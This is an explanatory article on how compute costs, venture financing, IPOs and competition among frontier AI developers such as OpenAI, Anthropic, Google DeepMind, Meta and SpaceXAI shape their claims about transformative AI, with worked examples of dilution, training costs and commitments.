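# The political economy of frontier AI companies: how compute costs, investors and competition shape claims about transformative AI

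## The companies, their stated missions and how start-ups are financed

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The main ones in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Several of their leaders say they are building AI that will match or exceed people at most work. To build it, the companies are buying chips, data centres and electricity on a scale that even Google's profits no longer fully cover. The political economy of these companies is the study of how their finances and claims affect each other, and how both affect corporate governance, safety and public policy.

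Chinese developers also build strong models, but they earn much less revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. The argument over money and mission is therefore mostly about five American companies.

### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. This last term is defined by effects rather than capabilities, so a system that automated only scientific research might be transformative without being general.

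Definitions of AGI vary, and money has sometimes depended on which one is used. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, both critics of the industry, collect several. They quote OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, instead defined AGI by whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. That definition would include a profitable enough chatbot business but exclude a brilliant machine that nobody paid for. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has said he has no one-sentence definition.

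The costs come from two activities, training and inference. A model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model's output becomes useful. A company has to pay for training before it has anything to sell. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Each answer takes time on expensive chips, so the cost grows with the number of customers, whereas a traditional software company can serve one more customer for almost nothing. "Compute" usually refers to the chips, data centres and electricity that both activities need, and to their cost. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

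### Five developers and who pays for them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole." *AI Generated Business*, written by the journalist Brian Merchant (2024) for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, recounts a 2019 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue." According to Merchant, Altman added that the company had made investors a soft promise that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When people laughed, Altman told them he sincerely believed this. OpenAI now has a great deal of revenue but still relies on investors, who valued it at $852 billion by the time it filed confidentially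 in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In *AI*, a newsletter post from late October, the technology analyst Michael Parekh (2026) put the sale in 2027.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic states its purpose in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. The purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity." The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared similar wording with the company's 2021 incorporation papers, which referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity."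 The wording has changed little, and Anthropic was committed to advanced AI from the start.

Anthropic depends on outside capital more to pay future bills than to cover past losses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that the company had raised about $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it. By the same reading, Anthropic had signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity in coming years.

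Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are financed differently, because each has a profitable parent. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. Google's parent, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from search advertising and cloud computing, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested that autonomous AI scientists will help cure cancer and eliminate all diseases in five to ten years, a remark that Hanna and Bender cite as an example of AGI's inflated promise. Meta states its ambition in its laboratory's name, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The laboratory released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, and Meta's social networks, with quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion, pay for the work.

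Until recently, Alphabet and Meta could fund their AI spending without outside investors. In the third quarter, Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash a business has left after paying for its operations and its new buildings and equipment, was negative by $9.1 billion. Its capital spending came to 121% of the cash from its operations, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, according to Luis Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Meta's free cash flow was negative by $2.1 billion in the same quarter, according to Amanda Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Meta also announced a new class of shares without votes. Existing shareholders will get one free for each share they hold, which raises no cash, but The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit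 amid AI race* (2026) explains that the new class will let Meta raise more money for AI while protecting Zuckerberg's voting control. A few years ago there was a clear line between developers that needed investors and those that did not, but the difference is now one of degree.

SpaceXAI fits neither description. Elon Musk founded its predecessor, xAI, in 2023 and merged it into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, in February 2026. Musk's announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), described the joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe." SpaceX sold shares to the public in June and has since renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence." *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment took in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion third-quarter revenue. That figure overstates revenue from the Grok chatbot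 because it includes computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, which also compete with SpaceX. The Starlink satellite internet service earns a steady profit, but SpaceX's capital spending in the quarter was $19.6 billion, more than its total revenue.

### How a venture round works

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with venture capital or something close to it, and the reasoning behind it still influences how people in the industry talk. A young company without profits cannot easily borrow, so it sells new shares to investors in a series of funding rounds. Each round is meant to fund the company until it achieves something visible that will justify the next round.

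In every funding round, the company and the new investors must agree on what the company is worth before the new cash arrives, which is called the pre-money valuation. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation. The new investors' stake is their investment divided by the post-money valuation. Because the company creates new shares for them, everyone else's stake shrinks, which is called dilution.

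Suppose founders hold all 8 million shares of a company. Investors agree it is worth $40 million and put in $10 million. At $5 a share, they receive 2 million new shares, a fifth of the enlarged company. Later the company needs another $50 million. The table shows what happens to the founders depending on whether investors then value the company highly or less highly.

| Stage | All shares | Price per share | Founders' portion | Value of founders' shares |
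|---|---|---|---|---|
| After raising $10m at $40m pre-money | 10m | $5 | 80% | $40m |
| After raising a further $50m at $200m pre-money | 12.5m | $20 | 64% | $160m |
| The same $50m, raised at $100m pre-money | 15m | $10 | 53% | $80m |

The company receives $50 million either way, but the founders give up 16 percentage points of ownership at the higher valuation and nearly 27 at the lower one. If investors believe the company will one day be enormous, capital is therefore cheaper for its existing owners, and the more capital the company needs, the more that belief is worth. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion "including the investment," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The pre-money valuation was thus $900 billion, and the new investors got under 7% of the company. At half that pre-money valuation,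 they would have got nearly 13% for the same amount.

Investors will pay for a distant possibility partly because of how venture funds make money. A fund gathers money from pension schemes, universities and wealthy families, usually for about ten years, and its managers keep a portion of the profit. Most of the companies it backs will disappoint. A fund might put $5 million into each of 20 start-ups, hoping to turn its $100 million into $300 million. If 12 of them fail and seven merely return the money, the last has to bring back $265 million, 53 times what the fund paid. The most a fund can lose on any one company is its stake, while the possible gain has no fixed limit. So a small chance of a gigantic company can be worth more to it than a good chance of a solid one, and a founder who promises steady 8% growth is unlikely to attract its money. Merchant argues that the very low interest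 rates of the 2010s strengthened this preference, and that investors grew used to backing scale and grandeur over reliable returns. In Merchant's account, OpenAI is the extreme product of that habit.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to companies as large as the frontier developers. An investor who bought into Anthropic at $965 billion and wants ten times the money back needs the company to be worth more than $9 trillion. Many late investors will settle for far less, but even a doubling implies a business so large that it is hard to picture unless AI takes over much of the work people now do.

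Start-ups seldom pay dividends, so their investors usually have to sell their shares to turn paper profits into cash. Sometimes a larger company buys the start-up, as Google did with DeepMind for a reported $500 million. Shareholders can also sell privately to other investors. The largest sums come from an initial public offering, or IPO, in which a company first sells its shares on a stock exchange. Eric Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic's IPO, in November 2026, was the biggest ever, ahead of SpaceX's in June. Edward Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the offering comprised 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had explained in its filing that existing shareholders would sell alongside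 the company, and that it would receive none of the proceeds from their shares. An IPO can thus both finance data centres and let early backers cash out. Insiders often have to wait longer to sell, and Musk's SpaceX shares, for example, are locked up until 2027.

### A chain of claims, and a rival reading

Critics of the industry use these facts to explain why its leaders talk as they do. They argue that high compute costs force developers to raise very large sums, and that developers make large claims because investors reward them. Rivalry adds to the pressure, because a company that raises less than its competitors can buy less computing power, and its models then fall behind. In their account, these pressures together also shape what the companies ask of governments. Each step could be true or false independently of the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

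The claim that compute costs drive fundraising looks like the best-supported step in the argument. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Even Alphabet has turned to outside money, although it has one of the most profitable businesses in the world. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions its plan to raise $80 billion for AI. The claim would fail if customers' payments caught up with compute costs and the companies kept raising money anyway.

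It is harder to show that investors reward large claims. The arithmetic of dilution creates an incentive to exaggerate, but that does not prove that anyone did. Janet Vertesi, danah boyd and colleagues argue in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026) that vagueness about what "AI" is serves the people who raise and distribute capital. They point to 2023, when entrepreneurs, academics and charities all recast their work as AI to win funding. This describes that year fairly, but it concerns the word "AI" in general and would apply to any fashionable term. A sharper test is to compare what a company tells the public with what it tells investors in an S-1, where misleading statements create legal liability. Mowshowitz found Anthropic trying in its filing both to claim a very large mission and to sound like a normal company.

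In May 2015, before there was any product, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Eleven years later, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Vertesi and colleagues draw on economic sociology to argue that dominant firms protect their position by pressing states for subsidies, lighter rules, or new rules that newcomers cannot afford. Hanna and Bender connect promises of AGI with two events in 2025: the launch of Stargate, a huge data-centre venture, at a White House press conference, and a House of Representatives vote for a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI. In both cases the promises accompanied the policy, but we cannot tell from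 this which companies asked for what, or whether the prospect of AGI persuaded anyone.

The rival reading is that the founders believed in transformative AI first, and that this belief explains the spending, since someone who expects machines to outdo people at most work will want a great deal of compute and will turn to whoever can fund it. The dates give this reading some support. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Merchant, who quotes the line, nonetheless thinks that OpenAI's founders had business aims from the start, including slowing Google and attracting researchers, and cites a November 2015 email in which Musk stressed the value of having the public root for them. An episode from 2012 fits both readings equally well. Hassabis described the dangers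 of AI to Musk, who by several accounts became newly interested in the subject, and who invested $5 million in DeepMind.

The two readings can both be right. A fund that needs one huge success will tend to choose founders who expect to build something huge, and the most convincing of them are likely to be the ones who mean it. In that case money can amplify the claims without anyone lying, so neither proof that Altman or Hassabis is sincere nor proof that large claims raise valuations would rule out the other reading. DeepMind doesn't fit the simplest financial explanation well, since it has had Google's profits behind it since 2014 and its chief executive still talks of ending all disease. But its listed parent has a share price to protect and researchers to recruit, and in 2026 Alphabet was also selling stock.

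## What frontier AI costs to build and run

A frontier developer's main costs are experiments, the final training runs that produce its finished models, inference, and staff. Few developers publish how much they spend on each. Epoch AI estimated the breakdown for three developers, using press reports about Anthropic and the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the table, research compute covers experiments and final training runs.

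| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total spending | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| Revenue | $4.5bn | $53m | $27m |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because they rely on second-hand reports, which leave some doubt about exactly how the company did its accounting. The figures for the Chinese companies come from their own accounts.

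OpenAI also spends a lot on finding customers. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Alina Maria Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). About $19 billion went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. The remaining $9 billion or so paid for the infrastructure and staff needed to run the models.

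Anthropic's finished models now earn far more than they cost to run, and most of its computing bill is for developing the next ones. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research, according to Jeremy Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Kahn's growth figures imply that serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in that period, down from nearly 90 cents a year earlier. Anthropic says its revenue is more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. The half-year totals give only about $1.35, so the company presumably uses a narrower measure or a later period.

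### Experiments and final runs

People often use a model's "training cost" to mean the cost of the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu (2026) estimated what share of research spending goes to final runs in a study for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

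They took MiniMax's and Z.ai's research compute spending from the listing documents. They then listed the models that each company released over a matching period, shifted one quarter later because the spending comes before the release. For each model they estimated how many arithmetic operations its training required, and converted operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

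Suppose training a model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, on chips that can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ a second. If the chips average a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour, the run takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million. Denain and Wu didn't know the exact speed or price, so they assumed 15% to 35% of peak for the main phase of training and $1.50 to $3 an hour, and ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random. At the extremes of those ranges, the example run would cost less than $4 million or almost $17 million.

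Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which put the company's research compute at $5 billion and its final runs at about $500 million. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai $216 million, so final runs were a minority of spending at companies of very different sizes. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does.

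A developer that wants to lead has to budget for ideas that fail as well as for the model it will sell, because it doesn't know beforehand which ideas will work. A follower can skip some of those failures, which affects how long the leader can charge high prices.

### Why the bill grows as computing gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

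Over the same period computing became cheaper. The performance of AI chips per dollar has historically risen by about 30% a year, and better software gets more out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But usage has risen faster than unit costs have fallen. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic case of the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases its total use. Demand was so strong in early 2026 that the hourly rent of AI chips rose by about 30%. Efficiency alone is thus unlikely to relieve developers of their need for capital, since customers want this year's model even though last year's could now be trained for less.

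### How profitable models add up to losses

A company can lose more money every year even though every model it makes is profitable. This happens if, for example, each model earns twice its cost, net of inference, in the year after the company pays for it, but each new model costs four times as much as the one before.

| Year | Spent on the new model | Earned by the previous model | Result for the year |
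|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | −8 |
| 4, if spending quadruples again | 64 | 32 | −32 |
| 4, if spending stays level | 16 | 32 | +16 |

If a model returns *m* times its cost a year later and development spending grows *g*-fold a year, the company's cash flow in any year is the previous year's spending multiplied by (*m* − *g*). With *m* = 2 and *g* = 4, the company loses twice what it spent the year before. The losses stop when *g* falls below *m*, either because spending grows more slowly or because models earn more relative to their cost. With *m* = 2, the company could still increase its spending by half every year and make money.

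This is a fair defence of a company that reports growing losses, which alone do not prove that its product is a bad business. But the company's results also depend heavily on its newest model. By the end of year 3 it has spent 21 units, 16 of them on a model that has not yet earned anything. Its first two models made a combined profit of 5. If the third brings in less than 11, the company will have lost money overall, even though two of its three models were profitable. At fourfold growth, the latest model always accounts for about three quarters of all development spending to date, so profits from earlier models cover only a small part of the money now at risk.

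This growth cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves them room to take a larger share. But if their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres. Worldwide capital spending on these is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and it would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth in computing power, even with better chips. Epoch AI judges this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Whatever its executives believe, a developer that planned to keep growing at this pace into the 2030s would be betting on transformative AI.

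A developer could choose to slow down earlier, but *m* and *g* are not independent. Customers pay a premium for the best model, so if a company kept its spending flat while its rivals quadrupled theirs, its models might soon stop returning twice their cost.

### Falling prices, followers and ageing chips

Price competition has already reduced returns. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 to price cuts on new models and contractual discounts, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The loss equaled 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and higher usage made up for it many times over. OpenAI, its main rival, is also cutting prices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery.

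Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a leading developer can charge extra for being ahead. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was as capable in cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The lag may differ in other fields. Suppose a developer expects a model to return twice its cost over twelve months, but an open-weight model matches it after six, and the developer has to cut the price by three quarters to keep its customers. The first six months return the model's full cost, but the next six return only a quarter of it, so *m* falls from 2 to 1.25. The model still earns back its cost. If the same happened to both earlier models, the loss in year 3 of the example would be 11 instead of 8.

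Followers can catch up partly because the leaders have already paid for the failed experiments. Denain and Wu write that knowledge spreads through publications, rumours, studying a rival's model, and training on its output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If copying saved a lot of money, followers should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Cheap followers haven't stopped the leaders from growing so far. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year when open-weight models were available throughout.

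Chips also lose value. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so its owner has to recover nearly all of the cost from what the equipment earns during its useful life. Writing off $20 billion of servers over five years means an annual charge of $4 billion, compared with $6.7 billion over three years. At the historical rate of improvement, a dollar spent on new chips buys 2.2 times as much computing after three years, which makes it hard to keep renting out older chips at their original price. The shortage of 2026, however, kept older chips valuable. A developer that rents can leave this risk with the owner, but only if its leases are short.

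### The latest accounts

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company gave two reasons in its amended S-1, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

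Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. The company had raised money by selling notes that convert into shares. When the shares rise in value, so does the amount it owes noteholders, and it has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. The same effect produced most of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, when Mowshowitz calculates that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a net loss of almost $42 billion for 2025, more than four times what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent that year. Cash flow and operating results are more useful than net losses for judging whether the business covers its costs.

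OpenAI is still a private company, so public knowledge of its accounts comes from documents it shares with investors. The figures in the table are from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Nolan, Rijo and Cristian Dina, 2026). The adjusted results leave out certain costs.

| | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
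|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Growth on previous quarter | 144% | 47% | 18% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.2bn | about +$2.5bn | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Both companies leave the shares they give their staff out of their operating results. These shares cost OpenAI $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Including them brings OpenAI's operating loss to about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic also leaves out its donation charge.

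The arithmetic of successive models roughly fits both companies. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. In the first half of 2026 alone, its revenue minus the cost of serving customers was $13.9 billion, or 3.4 times as much. At that rate of return, a company can quadruple its spending and nearly break even, as Anthropic did. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025 and expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026, which is 1.9 times as much before subtracting the cost of inference. Its compute spending was growing threefold, so the formula gives a large loss. The comparison is crude because OpenAI's research figure includes staff, and because part of both companies' 2026 revenue came from models finished that year. Still, it suggests that the companies' results differ more because of the revenue from their models than because of how fast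 they increase spending.

### Counting sales through partners

Part of the revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI comes from differences in accounting. Both sell some of their models through cloud companies, which run the models, bill the customers and keep part of the money. As Dina explains, Anthropic counts such sales in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $30. A developer that reports the full sale records $100 in revenue and a $30 cost, while one that reports only its share records $70 in revenue and no such cost. Both have $70 left, but the first appears 43% larger and has a lower margin on the same profit. The developer's share can also be small. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI historically received only 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's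 cloud, and it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026.

The difference caused trouble for OpenAI in October 2026, when it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Frank Landymore writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) that this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier, and that observers took the gap as a sign of weakness in the business. Sources told Axios that the higher figure had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. If the same proportion applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion on Anthropic's method. That is still less than Anthropic's $17 billion, but the gap is less than half the one reported. Counting sales this way would not have reduced OpenAI's loss.

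### What the companies have promised to buy

Besides the spending in their accounts, both companies have signed compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years. They often sign these before they have the revenue to pay for them. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*. A year later it had commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. An amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic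 Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments that the total does not include.

Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but its customers have committed to far less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, a little over 1% of what it has since committed to spend. Customers' actual spending has been much more reassuring. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much.

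Fixed commitments magnify the effect of a slowdown because costs stay the same when revenue falls short. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate. Assuming $71 billion for next year's compute contracts and $20 billion for other costs, the company would make $45 billion if revenue doubled. It would lose about $3 billion if revenue grew by 30%, which would be excellent growth for almost any other large business, and $23 billion if revenue stayed level. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale, and could easily survive one such year. But its commitments average more than $100 billion a year through 2030, so level revenue would exhaust that reserve in under three years. Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments and that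 it expects its growth rate to decline.

Buying too little compute is also risky. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth. At the same event he complained that "there are some players who are YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, which listeners took as a reference to OpenAI. Tae Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Altman judged demand better and that Anthropic's caution would hurt it. The $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter partly supports Kim's argument, but Anthropic came close to breaking even in that quarter and OpenAI did not.

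OpenAI's plans are of similar size. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July 2026 presentation in which OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February it had given investors a target of around $600 billion, though that figure may not have covered all the same things. In July it also expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over the five years, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. Stan explains that spending can rise while cash burn falls because OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction.

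The projection assumes that growth in spending will slow. If OpenAI's compute spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at a constant rate, it must grow about 65% a year to total $856 billion by 2030, far less than the recent threefold pace. OpenAI expects revenue to reach $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year. In effect, OpenAI is telling investors that its revenue will soon grow faster than its compute spending. But Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been roughly unchanged at $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI described itself as "rapidly growing."

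A developer with too much capacity can rent some of it out. SpaceX leased all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. It found a tenant because chips were scarce and Anthropic needed more. If demand slowed across the industry, several developers would be looking for tenants at once, and the rent would probably not cover what they had promised to pay.

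## Where the capital comes from

No venture fund could pay for computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so OpenAI and Anthropic have turned to much larger backers, above all the cloud companies and chipmakers that supply them. Such a backer is usually called a strategic investor, meaning one that also sells to, buys from or competes with the company it invests in.

### From $124 million to $965 billion

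Anthropic's earliest investors were not its suppliers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned that AI could threaten humanity, led its first round of $124 million in May 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates supplied most of a $580 million round in 2022, a few months before FTX collapsed. Google and Amazon invested in 2023. The table gives the main rounds since late 2024.

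| Round | Raised | Valuation including the new money | New investors' portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | 4.2% |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40bn | $300bn | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | 7.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | 7.9% |
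| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | 6.7% |

Anthropic raised almost 19 times as much in May 2026 as it did 14 months earlier, but gave up only a slightly larger share of the company. OpenAI gave up twice as large a share in its last round.

Two of OpenAI's suppliers promised almost two thirds of its $122 billion in funding. Amazon promised $50 billion, $35 billion of it subject to conditions, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised $30 billion. The Japanese investment group SoftBank put in another $30 billion, which brought its total investment in OpenAI to about $65 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI下调IPO前融资目标 估值降至1.25万亿美元* (2026).

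### Anthropic lists and OpenAI waits

Both companies sent the regulator confidential draft S-1s around the start of June 2026. OpenAI said it might not list for a while because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company," CBS News reported.

Anthropic first proposed to sell 825 million shares in its IPO at $70 to $78 each, but ended up selling more of them, at $83 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Existing shareholders sold only 2.4% of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic (2026), so about $79.4 billion went to the company itself. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy a further $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, even though American stock indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO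 price*). At that price the company was worth about $1.75 trillion.

In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. SoftBank was discussing investing only a few hundred million dollars, and 金融界 expected a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates to contribute the most. Some backers disliked OpenAI's attempt to present the lower valuation as a benefit to them. Still, $1.25 trillion would be 47% above the company's March valuation.

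### One dollar round the loop

Critics call much of this financing circular. A supplier, such as a cloud company or chipmaker, invests in a developer, which commits to buying the supplier's chips or computing capacity. The supplier then books those purchases as revenue. If shareholders respond well to the supplier's new orders, and the developer's next investors respond well to its new capacity, both companies' valuations rise.

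Suppose a cloud company buys $1 of new shares in a developer, the developer spends that dollar on the cloud company's servers, and running the servers costs the cloud company 60 cents.

| Event | Cloud company's accounts | Developer's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buys the shares | $1 of cash becomes $1 of shares, with no expense | $1 of cash, with no revenue |
| Developer uses the servers | $1 of revenue, 60 cents of cost, 40 cents of profit | $1 of cost |
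| A later round doubles the share price | A further $1 gain | More cash for each share it sells |
| Or the developer fails first | A $1 loss on the shares | Nothing left |

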